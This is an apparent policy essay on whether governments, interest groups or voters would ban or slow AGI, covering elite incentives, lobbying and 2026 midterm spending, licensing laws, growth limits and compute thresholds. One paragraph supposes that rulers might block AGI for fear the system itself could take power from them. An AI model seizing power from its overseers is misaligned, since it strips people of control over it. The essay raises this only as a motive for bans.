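The left side is what the elite risks, and the right side is what it gains if all goes well. Suppose the elite gets 100 a year now and would get 30 out of power, and δ is 0.95. If AGI would raise the 100 to 150, the elite resists only if it thinks its chance of losing power is above 44 per cent. If AGI would raise it to only 105, the threshold drops to 7 per cent.

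Whether rulers would block AGI depends on what they want. The rulers in Acemoglu's 2006 model care only about income, and under its blocking condition they would never block a technology that at least doubled output unless they also had rents to protect. If AGI is as productive as its developers hope, this suggests they would adopt it. But the quantities in the condition measure how well off the elite feels, and a ruler who is already rich and has an army may gain so little from a larger economy that even a modest risk of losing power could outweigh the benefit.

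AGI might raise that risk by making the owners of AI companies rich enough to challenge the government, or by putting so many people out of work that they revolt. It could also lower the risk if a government used it to watch opponents and to replace officials and soldiers who might disobey. The 2006 model excludes this possibility by assuming that γ is at least 1. If AGI made a ruler harder to remove, γ would be below 1, and the ruler would never block it.

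Rulers also have options between allowing a technology and blocking it. Acemoglu notes that an elite may try to monopolise new opportunities, or allow them while increasing surveillance and repression, accepting a smaller gain in return for a lower risk. With AGI, a government might forbid private companies to build it while building its own. This would be a real ban for everyone else, but it wouldn't necessarily delay AGI.

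The model predicts that politicians in a competitive democracy will allow AGI because voters would punish them for withholding prosperity. This prediction assumes that every citizen gains equally from new technology, so nobody votes against it, which may not hold for AGI. If most voters expected AGI to take their jobs, politicians would be more likely to lose office by allowing it, and fierce competition would push them towards the ban the public wanted.

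A one-party state doesn't have to win over voters in this way, and the model predicts that its leaders will allow AGI if they feel secure. China's economic freedom score rose from 3.74 to 6.16 out of 10 between 1980 and 2010 while its democracy score did not change, and Reason takes this as a case of an entrenched elite that reformed and kept power. The party could restrict AGI if it thought its security depended on controlling information or employment, but it seems more likely to insist on controlling AGI than to go without it. That control may still slow research. Acemoglu cites a study he wrote with two colleagues, which found that Chinese academics choose less productive topics to please the people who control their funding and promotion.

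On this theory, the governments most likely to block AGI are partly entrenched ones that fear being overthrown. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, whose governments are closer to the two extremes of entrenchment. If a dozen insecure governments banned AGI, their citizens might wait decades to use it, as Russians waited for railways, but companies elsewhere could build it without delay. Foreign rivalry also gives the two leading countries a reason to continue developing it.

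Rulers everywhere would have a reason to block AGI if they came to believe that the system itself might take power from them. Entrenchment against human rivals would give them little protection, and they could lose far more than office. In Acemoglu's condition, u_B would then be extremely low, so even a small p could justify resisting. This is the most direct way the political replacement effect could lead to a development ban, but rulers would have to take the danger seriously before anyone had built the system.

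## Who would lose and who would gain from artificial general intelligence

If the American government has little reason to block AGI, pressure for a ban has to come from people who expect to lose from AGI, and there could be a great many of them. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade, well over half of the total (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026, *Meeting the Coming Wave*). Sanders also sponsors the bill to ban superintelligence, so the figure comes from an advocate, but even a quarter of it would mean 25 million lost jobs.

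The gains have so far gone to many fewer people. The chipmaker Nvidia was worth $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 and nearly $6 trillion in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The table lists the main groups that would gain or lose and the law each would most plausibly want.

| Group | Stake in AGI | Law it would probably want |
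|---|---|---|
| Licensed professions | Lose fees that depend on an exclusive right to do certain work | A ban on AI in their own field |
| Unions | Lose members' jobs and bargaining power | Limits on replacing staff, and a say in how employers use AI |
| Copyright holders | Lose sales to AI imitations | Payment for training on their work, or a right to refuse |
| Firms whose product AI replaces | Lose customers | Protection, unless they can switch to selling AI |
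| Workers at large | Lose wages | Restrictions or compensation |
| AI developers, chipmakers, cloud firms and their investors | Gain revenue and share value | One set of national rules they can live with |
| Defence agencies | Gain military strength | An exemption from any ban |
| Users | Gain cheaper and faster services | None, and they rarely organise |

Most of the groups that would lose from AGI would settle for much less than a ban on it. Publishers, for example, mainly want payment. A ban on development would help all of these groups, but by Olson's logic each will pursue its own narrow law and leave the general ban to others.

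Many people would both lose and gain. A translator may lose work to AI but also use it to draft letters and hold Nvidia shares through a pension fund.

### Lobbying in Washington

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. American lobbying reports list the subjects a group raised but not how much it spent on each, so they don't show how much associations of doctors or lawyers spend on AI lobbying.

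AI companies' lobbying budgets are growing quickly. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the three companies' combined total at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap between that total and the sum of the reported figures to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

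These sums are small for such companies. Nvidia's lobbying spending for the quarter was less than a millionth of its market value. If Congress came close to passing a ban, the company could easily afford to spend a hundred times as much, so current budgets are a poor guide to how hard the industry would fight.

The companies are mostly lobbying over the terms on which they build and sell AI. Anthropic lobbied on subjects including children's online safety, export controls and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI raised copyright, safety oversight and security tests for its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

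### Spending in the 2026 midterms

In the midterm elections, the network that favours stricter AI rules outspent the network that favours lighter ones, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A third, much smaller group drew support from union members, safety researchers, and current and former OpenAI employees (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Despite the stricter side's higher spending, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained to reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

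| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races undecided just after the election |
| Public First | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stricter rules, with states free to add their own | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
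| Guardrails Alliance | Union members, safety researchers, OpenAI staff | Defeat for candidates whom the AI industry supports | At least $2.3 million on two races | Won both |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Federal filings show a lower total than the table, about $78.5 million, but they run only to 20 October and cover only federal candidates. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* takes that figure from CNBC. For comparison, Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, and the cryptocurrency industry's main committee spent $166 million.

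The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First's network spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39.

The victory hurt the winners' fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million, and the one Democratic donor whom Leading the Future had named said he would not give again. In the general election the AI committees mostly stayed away from close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that these races received only 5 per cent of the committees' direct spending, and campaign finance observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said instead that money does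 more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates, and both explanations could be right.

Both of the large networks promote AI, but they disagree about how tightly governments should regulate it. The $63 million on the stricter side therefore bought support for rules such as transparency and safety testing, and almost none of it helped the cause of a ban.

### The argument that protectionism will win

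*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a forum post, predicts that professionals will get AI restricted. It argues that headlines about automation are easy to ignore, but a lawyer or journalist can use ChatGPT at home and see how it could replace them. Professionals also staff the civil service, sit in Congress, write the news and fund campaigns, so the government responds to their fears.

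The post predicts that the restrictions will be presented as something else, such as protection for children or patients. It lists bans on AI in certain professions, more occupational licensing, child-safety limits, liability for model developers, and licences for AI development. It predicts that these rules will be badly designed but will still slow research and use.

Opposition has grown since then, partly from a group the post did not predict. Forty-three cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centres, and the residents behind those votes were worried about their communities rather than their professions.

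One commenter replied that AI promises net economic benefits to nearly everyone, including people whose jobs it threatens, so no coalition will form to stop it. Whether a person benefits depends on how much of their income is at risk. Someone who earns and spends $60,000 a year would gain $18,000 from a 30 per cent fall in prices, but would lose $60,000 if their job disappeared. The argument holds for people who keep most of their income or receive compensation. The commenter also assumes that people recognise the benefit, but two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI will do society more harm than good.

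The same commenter argued that large technology companies can block any serious restriction. A federal law has to get past the House, the Senate, the president, the courts and the agencies that enforce it, and the industry needs to win over only one of them to block it. If the industry had an independent 30 per cent chance of winning over each, a restriction would survive all five about 17 per cent of the time. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election when he said AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

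Veto points, the stages at which a bill can be blocked, protect existing law. Where a statute reserves diagnosis for physicians, an AI company needs a new law to offer it, and physicians can block that law by winning over one chamber of the legislature. The Leading the Future network also needs a new law, because it wants Congress to override state AI laws, and that takes 60 votes in the Senate. Money does not reliably buy a veto either. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

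The post's author answered that agencies could do much without Congress by stretching their existing powers, and gave the example of the federal moratorium on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, which a health agency imposed without a new statute. The agency acted quickly, but the Supreme Court ended the moratorium after less than a year, and in 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Agencies also answer to the president, so a new president can have their rules reversed. Agencies could plausibly delay a product by a few years, but decades of delay would need a statute or a long run of sympathetic presidents and judges.

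### When most voters expect to lose

If AGI threatens 100 million jobs, the losers would be very hard to organise, unlike the small, organised group in Olson's theory, but they would be numerous enough to win elections without a lobby.

American opinion is fairly hostile to AI, though the result depends on the question.

- Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026) reports a 2025 Pew survey in which about half of Americans were "more concerned than excited" about the increased use of AI in daily life. About 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers.
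- In 2026 polling by Data for Progress, about half of respondents viewed AI favourably.
- CNBC asked registered voters whether companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules. In that survey 52 per cent favoured the pause and 32 per cent favoured continuing without one.
- In exit polling, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

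The CNBC question comes closest to a development ban, but it describes a pause that Congress could end by passing almost any law. Someone who wants safety testing by next spring and someone who wants no AGI in their lifetime would both say yes. The exit poll question combines AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a data centre near their home counts the same as one afraid of losing a job to AI.

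The election results do not show that voters chose candidates because of AI, either. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

A frightened majority could still do more than a threatened profession to make a ban on AGI development likely. The majority has no single occupation to protect, so a narrow rule about courtrooms or hospitals would not satisfy it. People unsure whether they will lose their jobs may also vote against AGI before it arrives, for the reason Fernandez and Rodrik gave.

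However, a majority could also vote to tax the AI companies and share out the money. Voters may therefore be less likely to choose a ban if a party credibly offers them a share of the gains.

### What parties propose

So far, hardly any do. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched these for AI-related terms in many languages, found 19,411 speeches, and used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. They also used the model to record whether each speech treated AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker proposed to do. They withheld the speaker's party from the model. On 538 speeches that a person had also classified, the model's classifications matched the person's 97.8 per cent of the time on whether the speech concerned AI and work. Agreement fell to 85.8 per cent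 on a second set made up largely of difficult cases.

| Proposed response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Help adoption through investment and infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict AI | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate workers | 2.3% |

The second row is an upper limit on support for prohibition because it counts moratoria and bans together with milder measures, such as workers' rights over automated decisions, limits on surveillance and taxes on robots.

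Parties differ mostly over whether AI threatens workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called it a threat. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally and leaned towards adoption. Greens were evenly divided between helping adoption and regulating it.

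The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Their leaders could turn against AI if they thought it would win votes, and the near-identical views of Republicans and Democrats in the Pew survey suggest that an anti-AI candidate could find support in either party. But governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after allowing for ideology. A party that campaigns against AI might therefore soften its position once it is responsible for the economy, although the study cannot show that taking office makes parties more favourable to AI.

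Politicians also still rarely talk about AI and work. In 2026 about 1.7 per cent of speeches mentioned AI in some form, and a third of those concerned work, or roughly one speech in 175. The data end in April, before the American backlash of that summer and autumn, and they cover speeches, not votes. They are good evidence that no broad parliamentary movement for a ban existed by the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence about what parties will do when jobs start to disappear.

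### Moral backlash

People may also turn against AI for reasons that have little to do with income. In his 2023 contest essay on moral backlash, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that people come to see harmful things as evil and then shun anyone associated with them. He expects mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-enabled violence to provoke this reaction. Unemployed professionals would be especially effective opponents because they are educated, politically active and would have more free time.

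Miller thinks the stigma would drive researchers out of the field, make investors avoid the industry, and lead suppliers to refuse to serve it. He expects laws to follow, as bans on human cloning followed moral revulsion against it. He thinks a global ban is probably impossible unless the stigma is also global. He notes that laws weaken when stigma fades, as happened with cannabis.

By late 2026 the public had soured on AI faster than the stigma had spread. Miller expected unemployment to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years, but little more than three years after his forecast, two-thirds of voters expected harm from AI. Judging by Nvidia's value, investors had not been put off. The clearest sign of moral pressure inside the industry is the revolt at OpenAI over Brockman's donations, but those employees objected to their president's politics and kept working on AI.

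*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, another essay from 2023, argues that many people would resist even an AGI that worked exactly as its makers intended, because it would impose the makers' values on everyone else. The essay imagines asking everyone on Earth, one at a time, whether the owner of a finished AGI may switch it on, and giving each person a veto. It predicts that someone would use the veto before the hundredth person was asked.

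A commenter objected that the same reasoning would have condemned industrialisation, and that stopping it would have been a mistake. That is a fair reply to the view that people should stop AGI, but it does not show that they won't try. The thought experiment's weakness as a forecast is that it gives every individual a veto. Under majority rule, opponents need more than half the votes, and under the American Constitution they need considerably more.

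### AI companies as incumbents

The richest incumbents in this dispute may be the AI companies, because a cheaper rival or a freely available model could take away their income. They have good reason to want laws that restrict other developers' AI but not their own.

The protectionism post anticipates this. Its author thinks competition with China could push the government to back a few large companies with money and permission to work in some areas, and the companies would tacitly agree not to replace lawyers. On this view, the professions and the technology companies would become partners, and the public would pay for both.

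Rules can also unintentionally shut out small companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a threshold set at today's most advanced models will later cover many ordinary ones, including models from small firms that cannot afford to comply. He would instead regulate the leading companies as organisations, which would keep the burden on the firms best able to bear it.

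The companies' conduct could reflect concern for safety or pursuit of profit. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information. Ball notes that companies that share safety research directly may be breaking competition law, so a company worried about safety would want such an exemption, but so would one that hoped to form a cartel. Rivals might also need an exemption to agree to slow down together without legal risk.

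Money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president funded opposite sides of the Bores race. This suggests that the companies want more than to exclude newcomers, since otherwise they would presumably agree on the rules that do it. Someone suspicious of both could answer that each wants the rules that would hurt the other most. A better test of a company's motives is whether it supports rules that bind it more tightly than its smaller rivals. A company would pass by supporting a safety law that exempts small developers, but not by supporting a flat licence fee.

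None of this points towards a long delay. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised the White House that they would adopt internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Such measures may slow a company, but they leave it free to build AGI. Exclusive licences would also leave their holders free to build it, although the holders might take longer with fewer competitors.

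## Laws that keep AI out of occupations and markets

Many groups that would lose from AGI already have the kind of narrow legal protection they would want. Licensing laws that long predate efforts to build AGI would apply to it as soon as a company built it, and nobody would have to define intelligence or measure the system's abilities.

### How ordinary rules shut out AI

The table lists the main rules that can work as a deployment ban without mentioning AGI.

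| Rule | Who enforces it | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational licensing: only licence-holders may do the work | State boards, often made up largely of practitioners | A licence-holder uses the AI and takes responsibility |
| Unauthorised-practice rules: nobody else may advise on a particular case | Bar associations, prosecutors, competitors and customers, through the courts | The company sells general information or blank forms |
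| Human sign-off: a qualified person must approve the output | Licensing boards and sector regulators | The person approves it without reading it |
| Staffing clauses: the employer must keep certain jobs or do without certain machines | Unions, through arbitration and strikes | The employer opens a non-union site or buys out the clause |
| Product approval: nobody may sell the product until an agency clears it | Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration | The company makes no medical claim for the product |
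| Liability: whoever causes harm must pay for it | Injured people and the courts | Disclaimers, settlements and insurance |

A hospital whose insurer won't cover unsupervised AI will behave much as if the law had banned it.

The rules against unauthorised practice of law show how much a restriction can depend on who sues. They forbid non-lawyers to apply legal knowledge to a particular person's circumstances, and in some American states breaking them is a felony. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the case of Upsolve, a non-profit that helps people sued over debts. More than 70 per cent of defendants in such cases lose because they never respond. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but one of the boxes is for "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked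 a federal court to rule that the First Amendment protected them. The judge agreed, but New York appealed, and the higher court threw out the ruling because the judge had used the wrong legal test.

An AI system that explained the same form would carry a similar risk. Some legal researchers argue that software is not a person and so cannot practise law, or that it only provides information, as a printed guide does. The courts have not settled the question.

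LegalZoom, a company that automates documents such as trademark filings, has repeatedly faced lawsuits of this kind. Customers sued it in Missouri in 2011, and it paid them and changed its business model. The North Carolina State Bar imposed conditions on it through a court judgment in 2015, trademark lawyers sued it in California in 2017, and a customer sued it in New Jersey in 2024. Curl and colleagues treat this history as evidence that the rules deter innovation. The history also suggests that a company can survive the rules, since LegalZoom was still in business in 2024.

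Most states also restrict who may share in legal fees, so in practice only lawyers can own law firms. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose work Curl and colleagues cite, argues that large businesses with central billing and marketing could provide legal services for $30 to $50 an hour instead of $260. The ownership rule would apply to an AI company that wanted to run such a business, even if the company paid a lawyer to check every document.

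A sign-off rule lets AI do the work if a qualified person approves it. Ball warns that a central AI regulator would give every threatened profession a single place to lobby for such rules, and cites a Nevada bill as an example. The rule's effect depends on how long approval takes. If a lawyer needs five hours to write a contract and one hour to check an AI's draft, she can handle five times as many contracts. If she spends only a minute approving each draft, so that clients are paying for little more than her signature, she can handle 300 times as many.

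### Is AI already illegal in most of the economy?

In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, a March 2023 post on his newsletter pmarca, Marc Andreessen claimed that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy".

1. Prices have fallen for goods such as televisions and risen for education, health care and housing.
2. They have risen where regulation, licensing and cartels stop new technology from lowering them.
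3. As these prices rise and the others fall, the regulated sectors take up a growing share of the economy, which will approach 99 per cent.
4. The same rules will keep AI out of those sectors, and so eventually out of nearly the whole economy.
5. AI therefore cannot raise overall unemployment.

The price changes do not show that the law keeps technology out. A childminder may look after four children today, just as she would have in 1990, but her wage has to keep up with what she could earn elsewhere. Childcare therefore gets more expensive even without a legal ban, which economists call the Baumol effect. Andreessen himself says in *Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* that government subsidies also raise prices when supply is limited.

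By a rough count, "most" is also wrong. In *Marc Andreessen*, Mollman (2023) reports that Andreessen's 2017 list of slow sectors was eldercare, childcare, health care, education, construction and government. The corresponding industries in the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's accounts produce about a quarter of American output, or just under 40 per cent if all of real estate is added to allow for housing. Even if the law closed every one of these industries to AI, most of the economy would still be open, including software, retail, media and most manufacturing.

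Andreessen has since made a more modest claim. According to Fortune (2025), he said in 2025 that "a significant percentage" of American jobs are licensed, unionised or in the civil service, and that AI cannot replace the people in them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, roughly a fifth of American workers hold a licence, a tenth belong to a union and a seventh work for government. These shares add up to about 44 per cent, but the true total is well below that because the groups overlap. Many public school teachers, for example, belong to all three.

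Even in a licensed occupation, the law reserves only some of the work for licence holders. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on work they could bill to clients. Much of the rest went on finding clients, administration and collecting payment, which require no licence, so AI could make a small law firm much cheaper to run without doing any legal work.

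The third step of the argument confuses spending with output. A household might spend $50 on goods AI can help to make and $50 on protected services. If AI cuts the price of the goods by 90 per cent and the household buys twice as many, it spends $10 on them, and the protected share of its spending rises from 50 to 83 per cent. The share rises because AI has made the other goods cheaper, and the household is much better off.

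The conclusion about unemployment does not follow either. If AI eliminated many jobs in the open sectors, the people who lost them would need work in the protected ones, where licensing makes entry slow. A programmer, for example, would need years of training to become a nurse.

#### When professionals use AI themselves

Andreessen told his interviewer that ChatGPT is a better doctor than a human one but "can't be your doctor". Patients can already describe their symptoms to it, though, and the law mainly stops it from acting on its answer, for instance by prescribing a drug.

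Most American doctors use AI in some form, including to transcribe dictated notes, according to an American Medical Association survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. About 12 per cent said in 2024 that they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation to keep most doctors from handing their decisions over to AI.

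A law that allows only licensed physicians to practice medicine does not close the market to AI companies, because they can still sell systems to hospitals for physicians to use. The law protects the profession's role but not necessarily its jobs. If one radiologist with AI can read as many scans as five could before, a hospital can obey the law and employ fewer radiologists. An association that wanted to protect jobs would have to limit how much work each member could approve, which would be harder to defend as a safety measure.

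### Recent restrictions and openings

Some newer laws name AI directly. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar law in June 2025. Therapists in Illinois may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping, and the Illinois law probably doesn't cover companion chatbots that don't claim to provide therapy.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers. The state returned to the idea in 2026 with a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. A manager can satisfy such a rule by accepting the system's recommendation. The rule also doesn't protect a worker whose human managers decide to replace her with AI.

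Dockworkers have won stronger protection. Members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days in October 2024, and in February 2025 they ratified a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of ports on the US East and Gulf coasts until September 2030. Employers can still install partly automated equipment if they meet staffing terms.

Drivers have been less successful. In August 2023 California regulators allowed two companies, Waymo and Cruise, to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours, despite the city's objections. The state suspended Cruise's permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept operating. Governor Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human in every heavy self-driving truck, although the Teamsters union supported both.

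The dockworkers' advantage was probably that they could close the ports themselves, and their employers could end the strike by agreeing to a contract, without a governor's signature. Taxi and lorry drivers work for many companies, and a new entrant such as Waymo does not employ them, so the drivers have to ask the government for help.

Governments have loosened or postponed other barriers. Arizona has let nonlawyers own law firms since 2021. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions, a task that normally requires a licensed human. The European Union's AI Act was due in August 2026 to start requiring measures such as risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, including hiring and credit decisions. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

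The EU's duties would not have banned these uses, yet governments had evidently begun to retreat from even these moderate rules before they took effect. The port contract, the firmest of the new restrictions, lasts six years. A union that wants decades of protection will have to win the same clause again every time its contract expires, while the machines available to employers improve.

### How much growth could a deployment ban prevent?

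If the law reserved some tasks for people and AI did everything else, the reserved tasks would limit how much the economy could produce. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a formula for this limit. The paper uses it to study tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, but it applies equally to tasks that the law forbids AI to do. The paper mentions bans on AI in courtrooms and hospitals as an artificial bottleneck.

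Their model treats output, Y, as the result of a very large number of equally important tasks. Let I_i be the input to task i, such as hours of work, and A the general level of productivity:

Y = A × (average of I_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At ρ = 1, tasks are perfect substitutes. Below zero they are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest, as a shortage of surgeons would in a hospital with unlimited diagnoses. This bottleneck tightens as ρ falls further below zero.

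Before automation, people divide a total input I evenly over all the tasks, and output is A × I. Now let AI supply unlimited input to every task except a fraction f that stays human. The automated tasks no longer hold anything back. The people who used to do them move to the human tasks, each of which now receives I / f. Output rises to

A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

so the largest possible gain is f^((1−ρ)/ρ). With ρ = −2 and a quarter of tasks reserved, the exponent is −1.5 and the cap is 0.25^(−1.5) = 8. The gain has two parts. Four times as many people work on each reserved task, which multiplies output by four, and abundant automated work multiplies it by another two.

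The last column of the table gives the cap if displaced workers cannot enter the reserved occupations. This assumption removes the first part, leaving f^(1/ρ).

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Cap if ρ = −1 | Cap if ρ = −2 | Cap if ρ = −2 and workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 times | 89 times | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 8 times | 2 times |
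| 60% | 2.8 times | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |

If Andreessen were right that the law closes most of the economy to AI, even a perfect AGI would do little more than double output. If the law fully closed only his slow sectors, about a quarter of the economy, output could rise eightfold. The gain also depends on whether licensing lets newcomers into the reserved professions. When 25 per cent of the economy is reserved, keeping them out reduces the potential gain by as much as raising the reserved share to well over half.

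Sign-off rules are much less restrictive than these figures suggest, because the formula assumes that AI gives people no help with the reserved tasks. If AI let physicians and judges do five times as much, every cap in the table would be five times higher.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, which imply that ρ lies between −1.2 and −0.14. A value of −2 assumes tighter bottlenecks than these estimates imply. But the estimates are averages for the whole economy, and a particular task, such as ruling on a lawsuit, may be unusually hard to do without.

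The assumption of unlimited AI also overstates how much the law would limit growth. If AI could add only nine times the existing human input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold even if no tasks were reserved for humans. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, far too few for the caps in the table to matter. Until there are many more chips, the shortage of AI would limit growth more than the law would.

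The formula gives the size of the gain but not its speed. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when it exceeds 30 per cent a year, and at that rate an eightfold increase takes about eight years. The same increase spread over thirty years would mean growth of about 7 per cent a year, which is still faster than any rich country grows today. They think regulation could delay explosive growth but is unlikely to prevent it.

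### Do limits on use slow development?

Limits on use could slow the work on AGI itself in ways other than reducing revenue. Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that AI progress tends to slow itself down because faster progress creates more friction.

Some of the friction comes from inside the companies. A laboratory that suddenly gains millions of customers has to hire people for marketing, legal work and reliability, and may lose the culture that produced its discoveries. Chip factories and power supplies also take years to build, so running a very useful system for customers uses computing power that could have trained its successor. If an AI agent works twice as long each time and people use it twice as often, it needs four times the computing power.

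The rest comes from the public. Leicht compares the automation of weaving, which was sudden and led to violent uprisings, with the automation of farming, which was slow enough for people to find other work. He expects rapid AI progress to resemble weaving and politicians to respond with a crackdown. The American backlash of 2026 fits the comparison with weaving, but so far politicians have responded only with local decisions about data centres and narrow laws like the ones in Illinois and California.

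A deployment ban could also help development. If chips are scarce, as Leicht assumes, keeping AI out of hospitals could speed up training for a while by freeing the chips hospitals would have used, as long as investors kept paying. Leicht thinks they would stop without proof of large effects in the real economy. But licensing laws were already in force throughout Nvidia's rise, so investors seem to have found the parts of the economy those laws left open promising enough.

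Leicht concedes that anyone who expects AI to greatly speed up AI research will find his argument unpersuasive. He doubts AI will do this, because many companies have plenty of good engineers but have made no breakthroughs. METR's tentative finding that AI has sped up development at Anthropic is some evidence against his view.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly, because companies must turn models into products, users must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day, although no law prevented them from doing so.

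Removing a legal barrier to AI may achieve less than the barrier's opponents hope. Curl and colleagues point out that digital documents could have made lawsuits cheaper, but lawyers used them to overwhelm the other side with paperwork. Average litigation costs in large cases at Fortune 200 companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. If both sides have AI lawyers, each may file more documents, which a human judge would still have to read.

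This account also implies that slow adoption of AI delays its development. Narayanan argues in a set of slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If he is right, a rule that keeps AI out of hospitals also delays an AI that can do a hospital's work. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that contrasts this view with the *AI 2027* scenario, asks whether AGI can be developed in an "ivory tower".

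*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to play down AI's impact. The objection is strongest for AI research, which requires no licence and puts no patients at risk. A company can use its newest model for its own research the day the model finishes training. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself in this way, though they believe obstacles outside the laboratory would remain.

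They are probably right about hospitals and courts. But limits on use would hold back AGI itself only if developers also couldn't get the experience they need elsewhere. A company that could not let its system treat American patients could still train it on simulated ones, sell it to clinics in other countries, or learn from the physicians who use it under their own licences.

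## Laws that would stop advanced AI from being built

Banning AI from hospitals would not stop companies from training it. To stop training, a legislature has to restrict something developers need, such as computation, official permission, electricity or data. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would do so, and six weeks later the Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

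### What a law could restrict

A compute threshold limits the number of calculations that go into training. A developer can work out the number before starting, whereas nobody can be sure what a system will be able to do until it exists. Take a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers get roughly 40 per cent of that in practice. With 10,000 chips, a training run reaches the threshold after

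10²⁵ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $14 million.

OpenAI probably used more than 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so a limit on training at that level would cover almost every leading model since. It would miss capable systems trained with less computation, and better methods make these easier to build every year. It would also miss improvements from letting a finished model work longer on each question, because that computation happens after training.

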